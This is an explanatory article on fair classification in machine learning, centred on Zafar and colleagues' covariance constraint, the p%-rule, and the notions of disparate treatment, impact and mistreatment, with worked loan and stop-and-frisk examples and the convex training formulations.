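# Covariance constraints for fair classification and the notion of disparate mistreatment

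## What problem was the 2015 proposal meant to solve?

Fair classification is the branch of machine learning that studies how to keep automated yes-or-no decisions about people from favouring one sex, race or other social group. Programs that learn from past cases help banks decide who gets credit, employers whom to interview and courts whom to release before trial. In July 2015 Muhammad Bilal Zafar, Isabel Valera, Manuel Gomez Rodriguez and Krishna Gummadi, of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany, proposed a way to train these programs to accept similar shares of each group without using anyone's sex or race when deciding. Their method caps the covariance between a person's group and the score the program gives that person.

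### Scores, boundaries and losses

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes. For example, a bank might want one for loan applications. The bank's records contain a few numbers about each past borrower, called features, such as income and missed payments. They also contain a label, which is +1 if the borrower repaid and −1 if not. Training uses these records to find a rule that also works for new applicants, whose labels nobody knows yet.

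The simplest rules are linear. They multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. The score is written θᵀx, where x is the list of features and θ the list of weights. Suppose the trained rule takes income in tens of thousands of dollars, subtracts twice the number of missed payments, and then subtracts 3. An applicant who earns $50,000 and has never missed a payment scores 5 − 0 − 3 = 2 and gets the loan. Another, who earns $40,000 and has missed one payment, scores 4 − 2 − 3 = −1 and is refused. On a graph of income against missed payments, applicants who score exactly zero lie on a straight line called the decision boundary. With more features, the boundary is a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

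The sign of the score shows which side of the boundary an applicant is on, and its size is proportional to the applicant's distance from the boundary, so the literature calls it a signed distance. The exact geometric distance is the score divided by the length of the weight vector (here √5, so the first applicant is about 0.89 units from the line). For linear models, Zafar and his co-authors skip this division and use the raw score.

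The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes this as the general pattern. A score summarizes the evidence in one number, and a threshold turns that number into a decision. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the most accurate rule accepts everyone whose chance of a positive label is above one half. A bank that loses more on a bad loan than it gains on a good one should use a higher threshold.

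Training finds the weights by minimising some quantity. The number of mistakes on past borrowers is hard to minimise directly, because a small change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged but sometimes makes it jump. Logistic regression, one of the two classifiers in the 2015 proposal (the other is the support vector machine), therefore minimises a smooth loss: the sum over all borrowers of log(1 + exp(−y·θᵀx)), where y is the label. A borrower with a score of 2 adds about 0.13 to the sum if they repaid and about 2.13 if they defaulted. The sum is convex in θ, so every local minimum is a global one and standard software finds it reliably. The loss is a surrogate, meaning that it is easy to optimise and stands in for what the bank cares about. The 2015 proposal adds a second surrogate for fairness.

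A fairness constraint has to be added because nothing in the loss refers to groups. A mistake about a woman adds as much to the loss as the same mistake about a man, and the loss has no term for how many women or men get a loan.

### Acceptance rates and the p%-rule

A group's acceptance rate is the share of its members who receive the positive decision. If the bank accepts 30% of the men who apply and 21% of the women, the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 21/30, or 70%. The p%-rule requires this ratio to be at least p%. The bank fails the best-known version, the 80% rule, which comes from US hiring guidelines. It would pass if it accepted 24% of the women. It could also pass without accepting any more women, by lowering the men's rate to 26.25%.

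Much of the earlier literature uses the difference between the two rates, here nine percentage points, instead of their ratio. The two measures can lead to different conclusions. Rates of 90% and 81% also differ by nine points, but their ratio is 90%, which passes comfortably. The ratio also depends on which outcome is counted. The same bank rejects 70% of men and 79% of women, and 70/79 is about 89%. Anyone reporting a p% figure therefore needs to state which decision is the desirable one and how common it is.

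### Why deleting the sensitive attribute is not enough

Removing sex or race from the records before training, the natural first remedy, often fails because other features carry the same information. Barocas and his co-authors give the example of visits to Pinterest, which in the United States had a slight correlation with being female. One such feature is almost useless for predicting a person's sex, but a browsing history contains many of them, and together they can identify it fairly accurately. They conclude that the sensitive attribute is generally redundant in a large set of features, so a classifier trained without it can make essentially the same decisions.

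An older name for this is the redlining effect, after the lines that lenders once drew on maps around minority neighbourhoods. *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) illustrates it with US census records, where the task is to predict who has a high income. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women do, a gap of 0.19 and a ratio of about 37%. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the features as independent of each other within each class, predicted high income with a gap of 0.34. Removing the sex column reduced the gap to 0.28, still wider than in the data the classifier learned from.

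Kamiran and Calders (2012) ran the same comparison with a decision tree on four datasets in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. The figures are the gaps, in percentage points, between the groups' rates of positive predictions.

| Dataset | Trained with the sensitive attribute | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 11.09 | 9.32 |
| US census income | 16.48 | 16.65 |
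| Communities and crimes | 40.14 | 38.07 |
| Dutch census 2001 | 34.91 | 17.92 |

Deletion halved the gap in the Dutch data and barely changed it in the rest. One of the remaining columns in the US census data records whether a person is a "husband" or a "wife", which helps explain the result there. The tree's gap on the US census was slightly smaller than the 19.45 points in the data, so classifiers do not always widen gaps as naive Bayes did. Kamishima and colleagues attribute the widening to learning methods' general preference for simple patterns, which makes them handle rare cases, such as high-earning women, badly. It seems at least as likely that the gap widened because naive Bayes counts overlapping features as separate pieces of evidence.

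The labels, which we have so far taken as correct, are often open to doubt. Kamiran and Calders imagine an employment bureau that wants to automate matching candidates to jobs and counts a match as successful if the company hired the person. For senior posts, the companies have systematically favoured white men. A classifier that reproduces those labels perfectly will be measured as highly accurate while reproducing the favouritism. Kamishima and colleagues distinguish two ways a bank's decisions can bias its records. The bank may have turned minority applicants away without assessing them, so that they hardly appear in the records, or it may have assessed them and rejected people it should have approved, so that the labels are wrong. The second problem is hard to detect from the records alone, and correcting it takes outside information, such as a small set of fairly labelled cases.

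The 2015 proposal was meant for settings where past human judgments may be biased and nobody can tell which ones were right. *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017) names recruiting and lending as examples. If labels based on those judgments cannot show who deserved to be accepted, comparing groups' acceptance rates has the advantage of not using the labels.

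The argument is weaker when the labels are sound. Kamiran and Calders give the example of a borrower who might get help from relatives after losing a job, which banks cannot observe. If family support varies with ethnicity, then ethnicity does improve the prediction of who repays. They hold that using it is still unacceptable, and illegal. But equalising the rates here costs the bank money, whereas in the employment bureau's case part of the "lost" accuracy was only agreement with prejudice. They concede that an insistence on high accuracy "may be debatable" when the labels come from a biased process, but they keep accuracy as the yardstick because any alternative would need assumptions about which labels are wrong.

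They also worked out how much accuracy is lost by narrowing the gap. A classifier that gets every label right has the same gap as the data. Changing decisions in the smaller group narrows this gap with the least loss of accuracy, because each change there moves the acceptance rate most. Each percentage point off the gap then lowers accuracy by a fraction of a point equal to that group's share of the population. Women are about a third of the US census file, so closing its gap of 19.45 points lowers accuracy by about 6.4 points. Real classifiers make mistakes, but they also produce scores, so one can change the decisions nearest the cut-off, which were the least certain. In the experiments of Kamiran and Calders, this lost considerably less accuracy than changing decisions at random.

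However, doing so requires a separate cut-off for each group, and therefore knowledge of each applicant's group. Kamiran and Calders rule this out for their own methods. They argue that it can amount to reverse discrimination for which someone is legally liable, and that it is contradictory to use the attribute to make decisions independent of it.

### What was on offer in 2015

Researchers already had several remedies. Kamiran and Calders correct the training data and leave the learning method alone. In their toy example, a company hired four of five men and two of five women. Massaging uses a preliminary classifier to rank everyone, then swaps the labels of the highest-scoring rejected woman and the lowest-scoring hired man, so that three of each sex are labeled as hired. Reweighing keeps the labels but assigns weights: 1.5 to each hired woman, 0.67 to each rejected woman, 0.75 to each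 hired man and 2 to the one rejected man. The weighted hiring rate is then three in five for both sexes. For learning methods that cannot handle weights, resampling achieves the same effect by duplicating or dropping records.

On the US census data, a version of resampling that concentrates on borderline cases reduced the decision tree's gap from 16.48 points to 3.32, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. That is a good trade-off, but it isn't guaranteed, because these corrections equalise the rates in the training data and only an experiment can show whether the classifier's own decisions become more equal too.

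Calders and Verwer (2010), in *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*, altered the classifier itself. They tried adjusting the probability of a positive decision directly, training one model per group and balancing the two, and adding a hidden variable to represent the label that an unbiased process would have given. Kamishima and colleagues report that the pair of models did best. Their own method adds to the logistic regression loss a penalty proportional to the mutual information between the predicted class and the sensitive attribute, which is zero only when the two are statistically independent. A larger multiplier on the penalty increases independence but reduces accuracy. Their model has separate weights for each group, so it cannot score an applicant whose group is unknown.

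In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2019) object that most earlier methods handle only one sensitive attribute with two values, work with only a narrow range of classifiers, or address only one notion of unfairness at a time. The first objection applies to all three methods above. Kamiran and Calders point out that an attribute's values can always be merged into two, but a bank that compares black applicants with everyone else doesn't learn how it treats Asian applicants, and it still has to deal with sex separately. The second applies to Calders and Verwer, whose technique works only with naive Bayes, and to Kamishima and colleagues, whose formulas and experiments concern logistic regression, although they present the penalty as more general. Changing the training data works with many kinds of classifier, but Zafar, Valera and colleagues object that the loss in accuracy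 is unpredictable and that unfairness may persist on new cases.

The remaining complaint comes from the law. The authors took over two legal terms, disparate treatment for decisions that depend on the sensitive attribute itself and disparate impact for unequal acceptance rates, and they wanted a classifier free of both. A method that needs each applicant's group at decision time, as Kamishima's does, cures the second by committing the first. (The 2019 article credits Calders and Verwer with avoiding both, which is hard to square with a technique that trains one model per group and has to know which to apply.)

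Not every method of the time had every fault. A 2015 technique by Michael Feldman and co-authors alters the features until they no longer reveal the sensitive attribute. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that it can handle several sensitive attributes at once, but only if the other features are numerical. A 2013 method by Richard Zemel and co-authors learns a new representation of the data together with the classifier. The resulting optimization problem is not convex, so there is no guarantee of finding the best solution, and someone has to choose the size of the representation more or less arbitrarily.

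The covariance limit is appealing mostly for practical reasons. It adds one constraint per sensitive attribute to the ordinary training problem and leaves the problem convex. The method needs the sensitive attributes only during training.

### From preprint to journal

The four authors posted their first version on 19 July 2015, under a title ending in "A Mechanism for Fair Classification", and later revised it. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) published the paper as *Fairness Constraints*, with "Mechanism" changed to "Mechanisms" in the title, at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics held on 20–22 April 2017. Zafar and colleagues had already presented the companion paper, first circulated in 2016, at the World Wide Web conference in Perth on 3–7 April. It extends the idea from acceptance rates to error rates.

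An article published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in March 2019 combines the two conference papers, which are described there as preliminary versions. It puts acceptance rates and error rates into one framework and adds comparisons with newer competing methods, including one from 2018.

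## What are disparate treatment, disparate impact and disparate mistreatment?

Zafar and his co-authors work with three definitions of unfairness. Disparate treatment means that a person's sex or race changes the decision. Disparate impact means that one group gets the desirable decision more often than another. Disparate mistreatment means that the classifier makes more mistakes about one group than about another. *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017) introduced disparate mistreatment.

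### The definitions as formulas

In the formulas, x stands for a person's features, z for the group (0 or 1), y for the true label and ŷ for the label the classifier predicts. The bar in P(ŷ | x) means "given". A classifier is free of disparate treatment if

P(ŷ | x, z) = P(ŷ | x).

In words, once we know someone's features, learning their group does not change the probability of either decision. Two applicants with the same income and the same number of missed payments get the same decision, whatever their sex. In the earlier paper on covariance, Zafar and colleagues use a simpler condition, which is that the features must not include the sensitive attribute. A classifier that never receives z cannot use it, so it satisfies the formula automatically.

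The formula allows a bank to refuse everyone from one neighbourhood, even if nearly all the residents belong to one minority. In their 2019 article, Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that US law also counts this as disparate treatment if the bank does it on purpose, but they limit their own definition to explicit use of the attribute. (Courts look mainly for intent, which, as *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) points out, an algorithm cannot have.) The formula also holds for a classifier that uses the sex column directly if the features reveal the group completely, as "husband" and "wife" nearly do in the census data, because z then adds no information. The simpler condition rules that classifier out.

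A classifier is free of disparate impact if

P(ŷ = 1 | z = 0) = P(ŷ = 1 | z = 1),

that is, if the groups' acceptance rates are equal. This is the p%-rule with p set to 100, so a bank can pass the 80% rule and still fail this definition. The features have dropped out of the formula, so an auditor can check it with two columns of data, one for group and one for decision.

Disparate mistreatment needs a third column, the truth. In its most basic form, its absence means

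P(ŷ ≠ y | z = 0) = P(ŷ ≠ y | z = 1),

so that the classifier is wrong equally often about both groups. Any classifier that makes mistakes can violate this condition, while a perfect one never does. The 2019 article groups disparate impact and disparate mistreatment together as indirect unfairness, because a classifier can produce either without access to z.

### Five error rates

"Wrong equally often" has several meanings. Suppose 100 people apply to a bank for a loan, and 60 would repay it while 40 would default. The bank accepts 50 of them, including 5 who would default.

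| | Accepted (ŷ = 1) | Refused (ŷ = −1) | Error rate for the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay (y = 1) | 45 true positives | 15 false negatives | False negative rate: 15/60 = 25% |
| Would default (y = −1) | 5 false positives | 35 true negatives | False positive rate: 5/40 = 12.5% |
| Error rate for the column | False discovery rate: 5/50 = 10% | False omission rate: 15/50 = 30% | Overall error rate: 20/100 = 20% |

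The false positive and false negative rates divide the mistakes by the number of people who truly belong to a class. The false discovery and false omission rates divide the same mistakes by the number of people who received a decision. Each rate gives its own version of disparate mistreatment. For false positives, the condition is

P(ŷ ≠ y | y = −1, z = 0) = P(ŷ ≠ y | y = −1, z = 1).

Replacing y = −1 with y = 1 gives the condition for false negatives. Replacing it with ŷ = 1 gives the condition for false discoveries, and replacing it with ŷ = −1 gives the condition for false omissions.

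Zafar and colleagues suggest using the false discovery rate when acting on a positive prediction is expensive, as in treating a disease. A hospital would then compare the share of treated men who did not need treatment with the share of treated women who did not. But their method can constrain only the overall error rate, the false positive rate and the false negative rate. The false discovery and false omission rates are harder to compute with, and they left them for later work.

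A classifier can pass one version and fail another. Take two groups with a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 30% in each. If half of one group's members are truly positive, its overall error rate is 20%. If only a tenth of the other group's members are, its overall error rate is 12%, because the more common kind of person there is the kind the classifier handles better. Equal overall rates can be just as misleading, since one group's mistakes might all be undeserved loans and the other's all undeserved refusals. A claim that a system has no disparate mistreatment therefore means little until we know which rate its makers compared. (When base rates differ, no imperfect classifier of practical interest can equalise all five.)

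### Six pedestrians and three classifiers

The authors use a made-up example to show how the notions differ. It is based on New York's stop-and-frisk programme, under which police stopped pedestrians they suspected of carrying illegal weapons. Three classifiers, C1, C2 and C3, decide whom to stop. The features are a suspicious bulge in the person's clothing and closeness to a crime scene, and sex is the sensitive attribute.

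| Pedestrian | Bulge | Near crime scene | Weapon | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male 1 | yes | yes | yes | stop | stop | stop |
| Male 2 | yes | no | yes | stop | stop | – |
| Male 3 | no | yes | no | stop | – | stop |
| Female 1 | yes | yes | yes | stop | – | stop |
| Female 2 | yes | no | no | stop | stop | stop |
| Female 3 | no | no | yes | – | stop | – |

A stop is the positive decision here, so a false positive is a stop of an unarmed person and a false negative is an armed person who walks on. Counting gives these rates:

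| | C1: men | C1: women | C2: men | C2: women | C3: men | C3: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share stopped | 3/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| False positive rate | 1/1 | 1/1 | 0/1 | 1/1 | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| False negative rate | 0/2 | 1/2 | 0/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| False discovery rate | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| False omission rate | undefined | 1/1 | 0/1 | 1/1 | 1/1 | 1/1 |
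| Overall error rate | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

C1 stops anyone who has a bulge or is near a crime scene. It ignores sex, so there is no disparate treatment. It has disparate impact, because it stops every man but only two-thirds of the women. The ratio of the stop rates is 67%, but the desirable outcome is not being stopped, and the ratio for that outcome is zero, because a third of the women and none of the men avoid a stop. C1 also has disparate mistreatment, which leaves the men worse off, because it catches both armed men but misses one of the two armed women.

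C2 stops men who have a bulge and women who are not near a crime scene. Male 1 and Female 1 have identical features, but C2 stops only him, which is disparate treatment. It stops two-thirds of each sex, so there is no disparate impact. But both its mistakes involve women, since it stops the one who is unarmed and misses one of the two who are armed.

C3 stops men who are near a crime scene and women who have a bulge. Male 2 and Female 2 have the same features, but C3 stops only Female 2, so it too has disparate treatment. But it stops equal shares of men and women, and all five of its error rates are the same for both groups. Equal error rates do not guarantee accuracy. C3 makes four wrong decisions out of six, compared with three for C1 and two for C2.

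None of the paper's classifiers avoids all three kinds of unfairness, but a rule that stops only people who have a bulge and are near a crime scene would. It catches Male 1 and Female 1 and misses one armed man and one armed woman. The rule does not use sex, every rate is the same for men and women, and it makes two mistakes, as few as C2.

That rule exists partly because the base rates in the example are equal, since two of the three men and two of the three women carry weapons. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which they differ. A bank preselects mortgage applications, and in its test data a third of experienced workers repaid on time, but only a tenth of young workers did. If the classifier's false positive and false negative rates are 30% in both groups, it selects 43% of the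 experienced workers and 34% of the young ones. To select 30% of each group while keeping both false negative rates at 30%, it needs a false positive rate of 10% for the experienced workers and about 26% for the young ones. The bank therefore has to choose between unequal selection rates and unequal false positive rates.

### Which notion to use

Zafar and colleagues choose which rates to compare based on how reliable the labels are. Where past judgments may be biased and nobody can check them, they compare acceptance rates, as in the 2015 proposal, because error rates would be misleading. Suppose an employer used to turn away qualified women. If a classifier accepts such a woman, the decision counts as a false positive when checked against the employer's records, so equalising error rates would mean equalising disagreement with the employer's prejudice. The classifier still learns from these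 labels, so they must contain some information about the truth. In the covariance paper, Zafar and colleagues assume that biased labels do, and note that there would otherwise be no point in training a classifier.

When it is possible to check which decisions were correct, the authors prefer to compare error rates. Acceptance rates may differ because the share of people who qualify differs between groups, and equalizing them could mean refusing qualified people from one group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) makes two related objections to equal acceptance rates. First, a lender can meet the condition by picking good borrowers in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as the percentages match. This can happen without malice if the lender has little data on the second group. Second, when base rates differ, the condition rules out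 even a perfect classifier, which lends to exactly the people who will repay.

The paper on disparate mistreatment lists loan approvals among the cases where past labels are unreliable, but also uses them as an example of where to equalise false negative rates, which depends on reliable labels. Both can be right if they refer to different labels. The label could be a loan officer's past decision, which is a judgment, or whether the borrower repaid, which is a fact. Bargh and colleagues make the same distinction between repayment and past hiring decisions.

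A bank finds out whether the people it accepted repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. It therefore cannot tell which refusals were false negatives, which it is supposed to count. The police have the same problem with the people they do not search. Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016), in *Precinct or prejudice?*, analysed three million New York stops over five years and estimated, for each stop on suspicion of a weapon, how likely the person was to have one. Zafar and colleagues cite this research as showing higher false positive rates for black people than for white people. By their own definitions, though, a record of stops can reveal only the false discovery rate, the share of stopped people who were unarmed. The false positive rate also depends on how many unarmed people the police left alone, which the record does not include. The condition that ground truth is available is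 therefore stronger than it looks, and many of the settings that interest people in this field meet it only in part.

A designer who decides to equalise error rates must still choose which ones. For pretrial decisions, the authors suggest equal false positive rates. The positive class there is people who will reoffend, so a false positive leads to jailing someone who would have done no harm, and they quote the jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer. For loans, they suggest equal false negative rates, so that creditworthy people in one group are not refused more often than those in another. Both choices equalise the mistake that wrongly denies someone a good outcome. The names differ because "positive" means jail in one case and a loan in the other. If the bank had coded default as the positive class, it would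 need to equalise false positives.

### Equalized odds and equality of opportunity

Hardt, Price and Srebro reached nearly the same definitions at about the same time. Their criterion, *equalized odds*, requires the prediction to be independent of the group once we know the true outcome. For yes-or-no decisions this means

P(ŷ = 1 | y, z = 0) = P(ŷ = 1 | y, z = 1) for both values of y.

The formula equalises false positive rates when y = −1 and true positive rates when y = 1. The true positive rate is the share of deserving people whom the classifier accepts. It equals one minus the false negative rate, so equalising true positive rates also equalises false negative rates. Equalized odds therefore means that there is no disparate mistreatment in either false positives or false negatives.

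Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker criterion, *equal opportunity* or *equality of opportunity*, which keeps only the condition for y = 1. They assume that y = 1 is the favourable outcome, such as repaying a loan or earning a promotion. Under this criterion, people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group, but the chance may differ between groups for people who would default. In the 2017 paper's terms, this is equality of false negative rates, which its authors suggest for lending.

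Zafar and colleagues call the two notions equivalent, which is true only for false positive and false negative rates. Equalized odds does not guarantee equal overall error rates, as the example with 20% and 12% showed, nor does it require equal false discovery or false omission rates. However, it extends to scores. If a score is independent of the group given the true outcome, applying any single cut-off to it satisfies equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues enforce their criterion by adjusting a finished classifier using each person's group, while Zafar and colleagues constrain the training.

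Hardt's terms, equalized odds and equal opportunity, are now more widely used than disparate mistreatment. *The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) still listed equalized odds and lack of disparate mistreatment side by side, as if they were separate notions. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) names demographic parity, equalized odds, equal opportunity and predictive parity as the most widely used criteria for comparing groups. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the first three "standard".

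| What is equal across groups | In the authors' terms | Usual name now |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rates | No disparate impact | Demographic parity or statistical parity |
| False positive and false negative rates | No disparate mistreatment in either | Equalized odds |
| False negative rates | No disparate mistreatment in false negatives | Equal opportunity |
| False positive rates | No disparate mistreatment in false positives | Predictive equality |
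| False discovery rates | No disparate mistreatment in false discoveries | Predictive parity |

The older term, "disparate mistreatment", is now used mostly as a synonym or a heading. Bargh and colleagues give it as another name for equalized odds, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) still sorts fairness definitions into disparate impact, disparate mistreatment and disparate treatment. The name probably didn't help, because it sounds like a third legal doctrine. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey, points out that no legal framework supports it.

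Writers now use "disparate treatment" to mean different things. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* equates it with individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar decisions. This principle is stricter than the formula above because it also covers people whose features differ slightly, and it requires someone to define what counts as similar. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites Zafar and colleagues for a "disparate treatment" formula that compares a group's acceptance rate with that of the whole population. In Zafar and colleagues' own terms, that formula measures disparate impact.

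## How does the covariance constraint work?

The covariance constraint limits the gap between two groups' average scores. Zafar and his co-authors wanted to limit the gap between acceptance rates, but they used average scores because those are much easier to optimise.

### Why not constrain acceptance rates directly?

Suppose a bank has records of four applicants, two from group 0 and two from group 1. The records show each applicant's savings, in tens of thousands of dollars, and years at their current address. The last two columns give their scores under two possible sets of weights.

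| Applicant | Group (z) | Savings | Years at address | Score, θ = (1, 0) | Score, θ = (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Mean of group 0 | | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Mean of group 1 | | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

With the weights (1, 0), the bank looks only at savings. If it accepts everyone with more than $30,000, only B gets a loan. The acceptance rates are 50% and 0%, so the ratio in the p%-rule is zero. Lowering the cut-off to $25,000 or $21,000 doesn't change the ratio, because nobody else qualifies. When the cut-off drops just below $20,000, A and D both qualify, and the ratio jumps to 50%. As with the number of mistakes, almost every small change leaves the ratio the same, so training software that works in small steps cannot use it to choose a direction.

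*Learning Fair Classifiers* (Zafar, Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2015), an early version of the covariance paper, gives this flatness as one of two obstacles. The other is that the p%-rule is not convex. In a convex problem, any point between two permitted solutions is also permitted. The p%-rule can break this condition, even with two large groups of equal size. A cut-off of zero accepts everyone, which gives a ratio of 100%. A very high cut-off might accept only the richest member of each group, which also gives 100%. Halfway between the two, the bank might accept most of one group and hardly anyone from the other, which gives a low ratio. The solutions that satisfy the p%-rule can therefore lie in separate patches, and a solver can find the best solution in one patch but miss a better one in another.

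Olfat and Aswani (2017), in *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines*, tried to solve the problem exactly anyway. They gave each applicant an extra variable that is 1 if the classifier accepts them and 0 if not, but found commercial solvers too slow on all but very small datasets. Part of the difficulty, as Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk (2024) explain in *Fair and Accurate Regression*, is that solvers for such problems start from an easier version in which the extra variables can be fractions. The solver can then mark every applicant as half accepted, which makes the acceptance rates equal whatever the weights are, so the easier version gives no information about which weights are fair. Deza and colleagues found stronger formulations that avoid this, but they also point out that the exact problem is NP-hard even with a single cut-off, so no known method solves every case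 in a reasonable time.

### From acceptance rates to average scores

The decision boundary covariance is

(1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) d(xᵢ),

where N is the number of people in the training set, zᵢ is person i's group, z̄ is the average of z, and d(xᵢ) is the person's signed distance from the boundary. A covariance normally subtracts the average from both quantities. Subtracting it from the distances is unnecessary here, because the terms zᵢ − z̄ add up to zero and any constant added to all the distances cancels out.

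In the example, z̄ is 0.5, so each member of group 0 has a factor of −0.5 and each member of group 1 a factor of 0.5. With weights (1, 0), the sum is −0.5·2 − 0.5·4 + 0.5·0 + 0.5·2 = −2. Dividing by four gives a covariance of −0.5. The minus sign means group 1 scores lower on average.

To write this more simply, let p be group 1's share of the training set, which is also the average of z, and let m₁ and m₀ be the two groups' mean distances.

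- Group 1 has pN members, each with the factor 1 − p. Together they contribute p(1 − p)m₁.
- Group 0 has (1 − p)N members, each with the factor −p. Together they contribute −p(1 − p)m₀.

The covariance is therefore

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀).

In the example, this is 0.25 × (1 − 3) = −0.5, as before. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis state the same result as a theorem, with the group sizes written out, in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025).

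The covariance constraint is a surrogate for a limit on the difference in acceptance rates. *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) rewrites that difference as an average of (zᵢ − p) times the decision (1 for acceptance, 0 for refusal), divided by p(1 − p). Replacing the decision with the score and moving the constant p(1 − p) to the other side gives the covariance constraint. Khatti and colleagues describe this as replacing a step with a straight line. Every accepted applicant counts equally towards an acceptance rate, but in the covariance an applicant with a score of 10 counts ten times as much as one with a score of 1, and applicants below the boundary count too, so equal average scores do not guarantee equal acceptance rates.

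The factor p(1 − p) affects how strict a given threshold c is. It is largest, at 0.25, when the groups are the same size, and shrinks as one group becomes rare. Zafar and colleagues use a census dataset with 14,695 women among 45,222 people, and a bank marketing dataset where only 1,978 of 41,188 people fall outside the ages of 25 to 60. With c = 0.1, the mean scores of women and men may differ by at most 0.46, but those of the two age groups may differ by up to 2.19. In logistic regression the score is the logarithm of the odds of a positive label, so a gap of 2.19 means roughly a ninefold difference in typical odds. A value of c that works well on one dataset may therefore do very little on another.

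### One linear condition on the weights

In a linear model, a group's mean score is the score of its mean member. The covariance is therefore

p(1 − p) θᵀ(x̄₁ − x̄₀),

where x̄₁ and x̄₀ are the lists of the groups' average features. In the example these are (1, 2) and (3, 1), and the difference is (−2, 1). The covariance is

0.25(−2θ₁ + θ₂).

Setting c = 0 forces θ₂ = 2θ₁. A year at the same address must then count twice as much as $10,000 in savings, regardless of how well each feature predicts repayment. The weights (1, 2) meet this condition and give both groups a mean score of 5. With c = 0.1, the quantity −2θ₁ + θ₂ can be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.4, so if θ₁ is 1, θ₂ can be anything from 1.6 to 2.4.

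When c = 0, the decision boundary on a graph of savings against years must run parallel to the line through the two groups' averages. This fixes the boundary's slope, so training can choose only the cut-off and the size of the weights. The restriction is severe with two features but mild with a hundred, because it still leaves ninety-nine weights free. Removing all variation along the line between the averages from the features, then training as usual, would give the same classifier.

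Olfat and Aswani, and *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints* (2016), both reach this linear condition by approximating the difference in acceptance rates, and both identify it as the constraint that Zafar and his co-authors had derived from covariance. The condition depends on the sensitive attribute only through each group's size and average features, so once these are computed, the solver doesn't need any individual's sex or race.

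The condition does not depend on the cut-off, because adding a constant to every score changes both means equally. Olfat and Aswani consider this an advantage because they want classifiers that are fair at every cut-off, although they also call the condition "fairly weak". Lohaus and colleagues consider it a defect. With the weights (1, 2), the classifier accepts B and D, one from each group, at a cut-off of 5, but only B at a cut-off of 7. The p% ratio falls from 100% to zero, while the covariance is zero in both cases.

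### Training with the constraint

Logistic regression with the constraint is the following problem:

minimise Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ θᵀxᵢ))

subject to −c ≤ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) θᵀxᵢ ≤ c.

The first line is the ordinary logistic loss. Zafar and colleagues give everyone an extra feature that always equals −1, so that the cut-off is one of the weights. The second line confines θ to the region between two parallel planes. This region and the loss are both convex, so every local minimum is a global one. The problem always has a solution, because setting all the weights to zero satisfies the constraint. If the ordinary classifier's covariance is already within the limit, the constraint has no effect. Otherwise, reducing c moves the planes closer together and raises the loss.

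One can also replace the constraint with a penalty by adding λ times the absolute covariance to the loss. Each value of the limit c corresponds to some value of λ, which is the extra loss per unit of covariance removed. The advantage of the constraint is that the user sets c directly instead of finding the right λ by trial and error.

The authors' code, in the *fair classification* repository on GitHub, needs only standard scientific Python libraries for this problem, while their later methods also require specialised optimisation packages. The Python package fairensics, adapted from that code, starts from random weights and uses a general-purpose solver. Because the problem is convex, the starting point should not affect the resulting classifier.

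The covariance constraint is convex because the score θᵀx is linear in θ. Zafar and colleagues explain the convexity by saying that the signed distance is a convex function of the weights, but this is not quite enough. The factors zᵢ − z̄ are negative for group 0, and a convex function multiplied by a negative number is generally no longer convex. The limit also applies in both directions, so the covariance and its negative must both be convex, and only linear functions (plus a constant) have that property. This also explains why Zafar and colleagues use the raw score instead of the true geometric distance, which is not linear in θ. One can compute the same covariance for a neural network, as Khatti and colleagues do in their notation, but a network's score is not linear in its weights, so the guarantee of finding the best solution is lost.

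The support vector machine, or SVM, looks for a boundary with a wide empty margin on either side. The margin is the strip where scores lie between −1 and 1, and its width is 2 divided by the length of θ, so small weights mean a wide margin. The linear version with the constraint is

minimise ‖θ‖² + C Σ ξᵢ

subject to yᵢ θᵀxᵢ ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every person i,

and −c ≤ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) θᵀxᵢ ≤ c.

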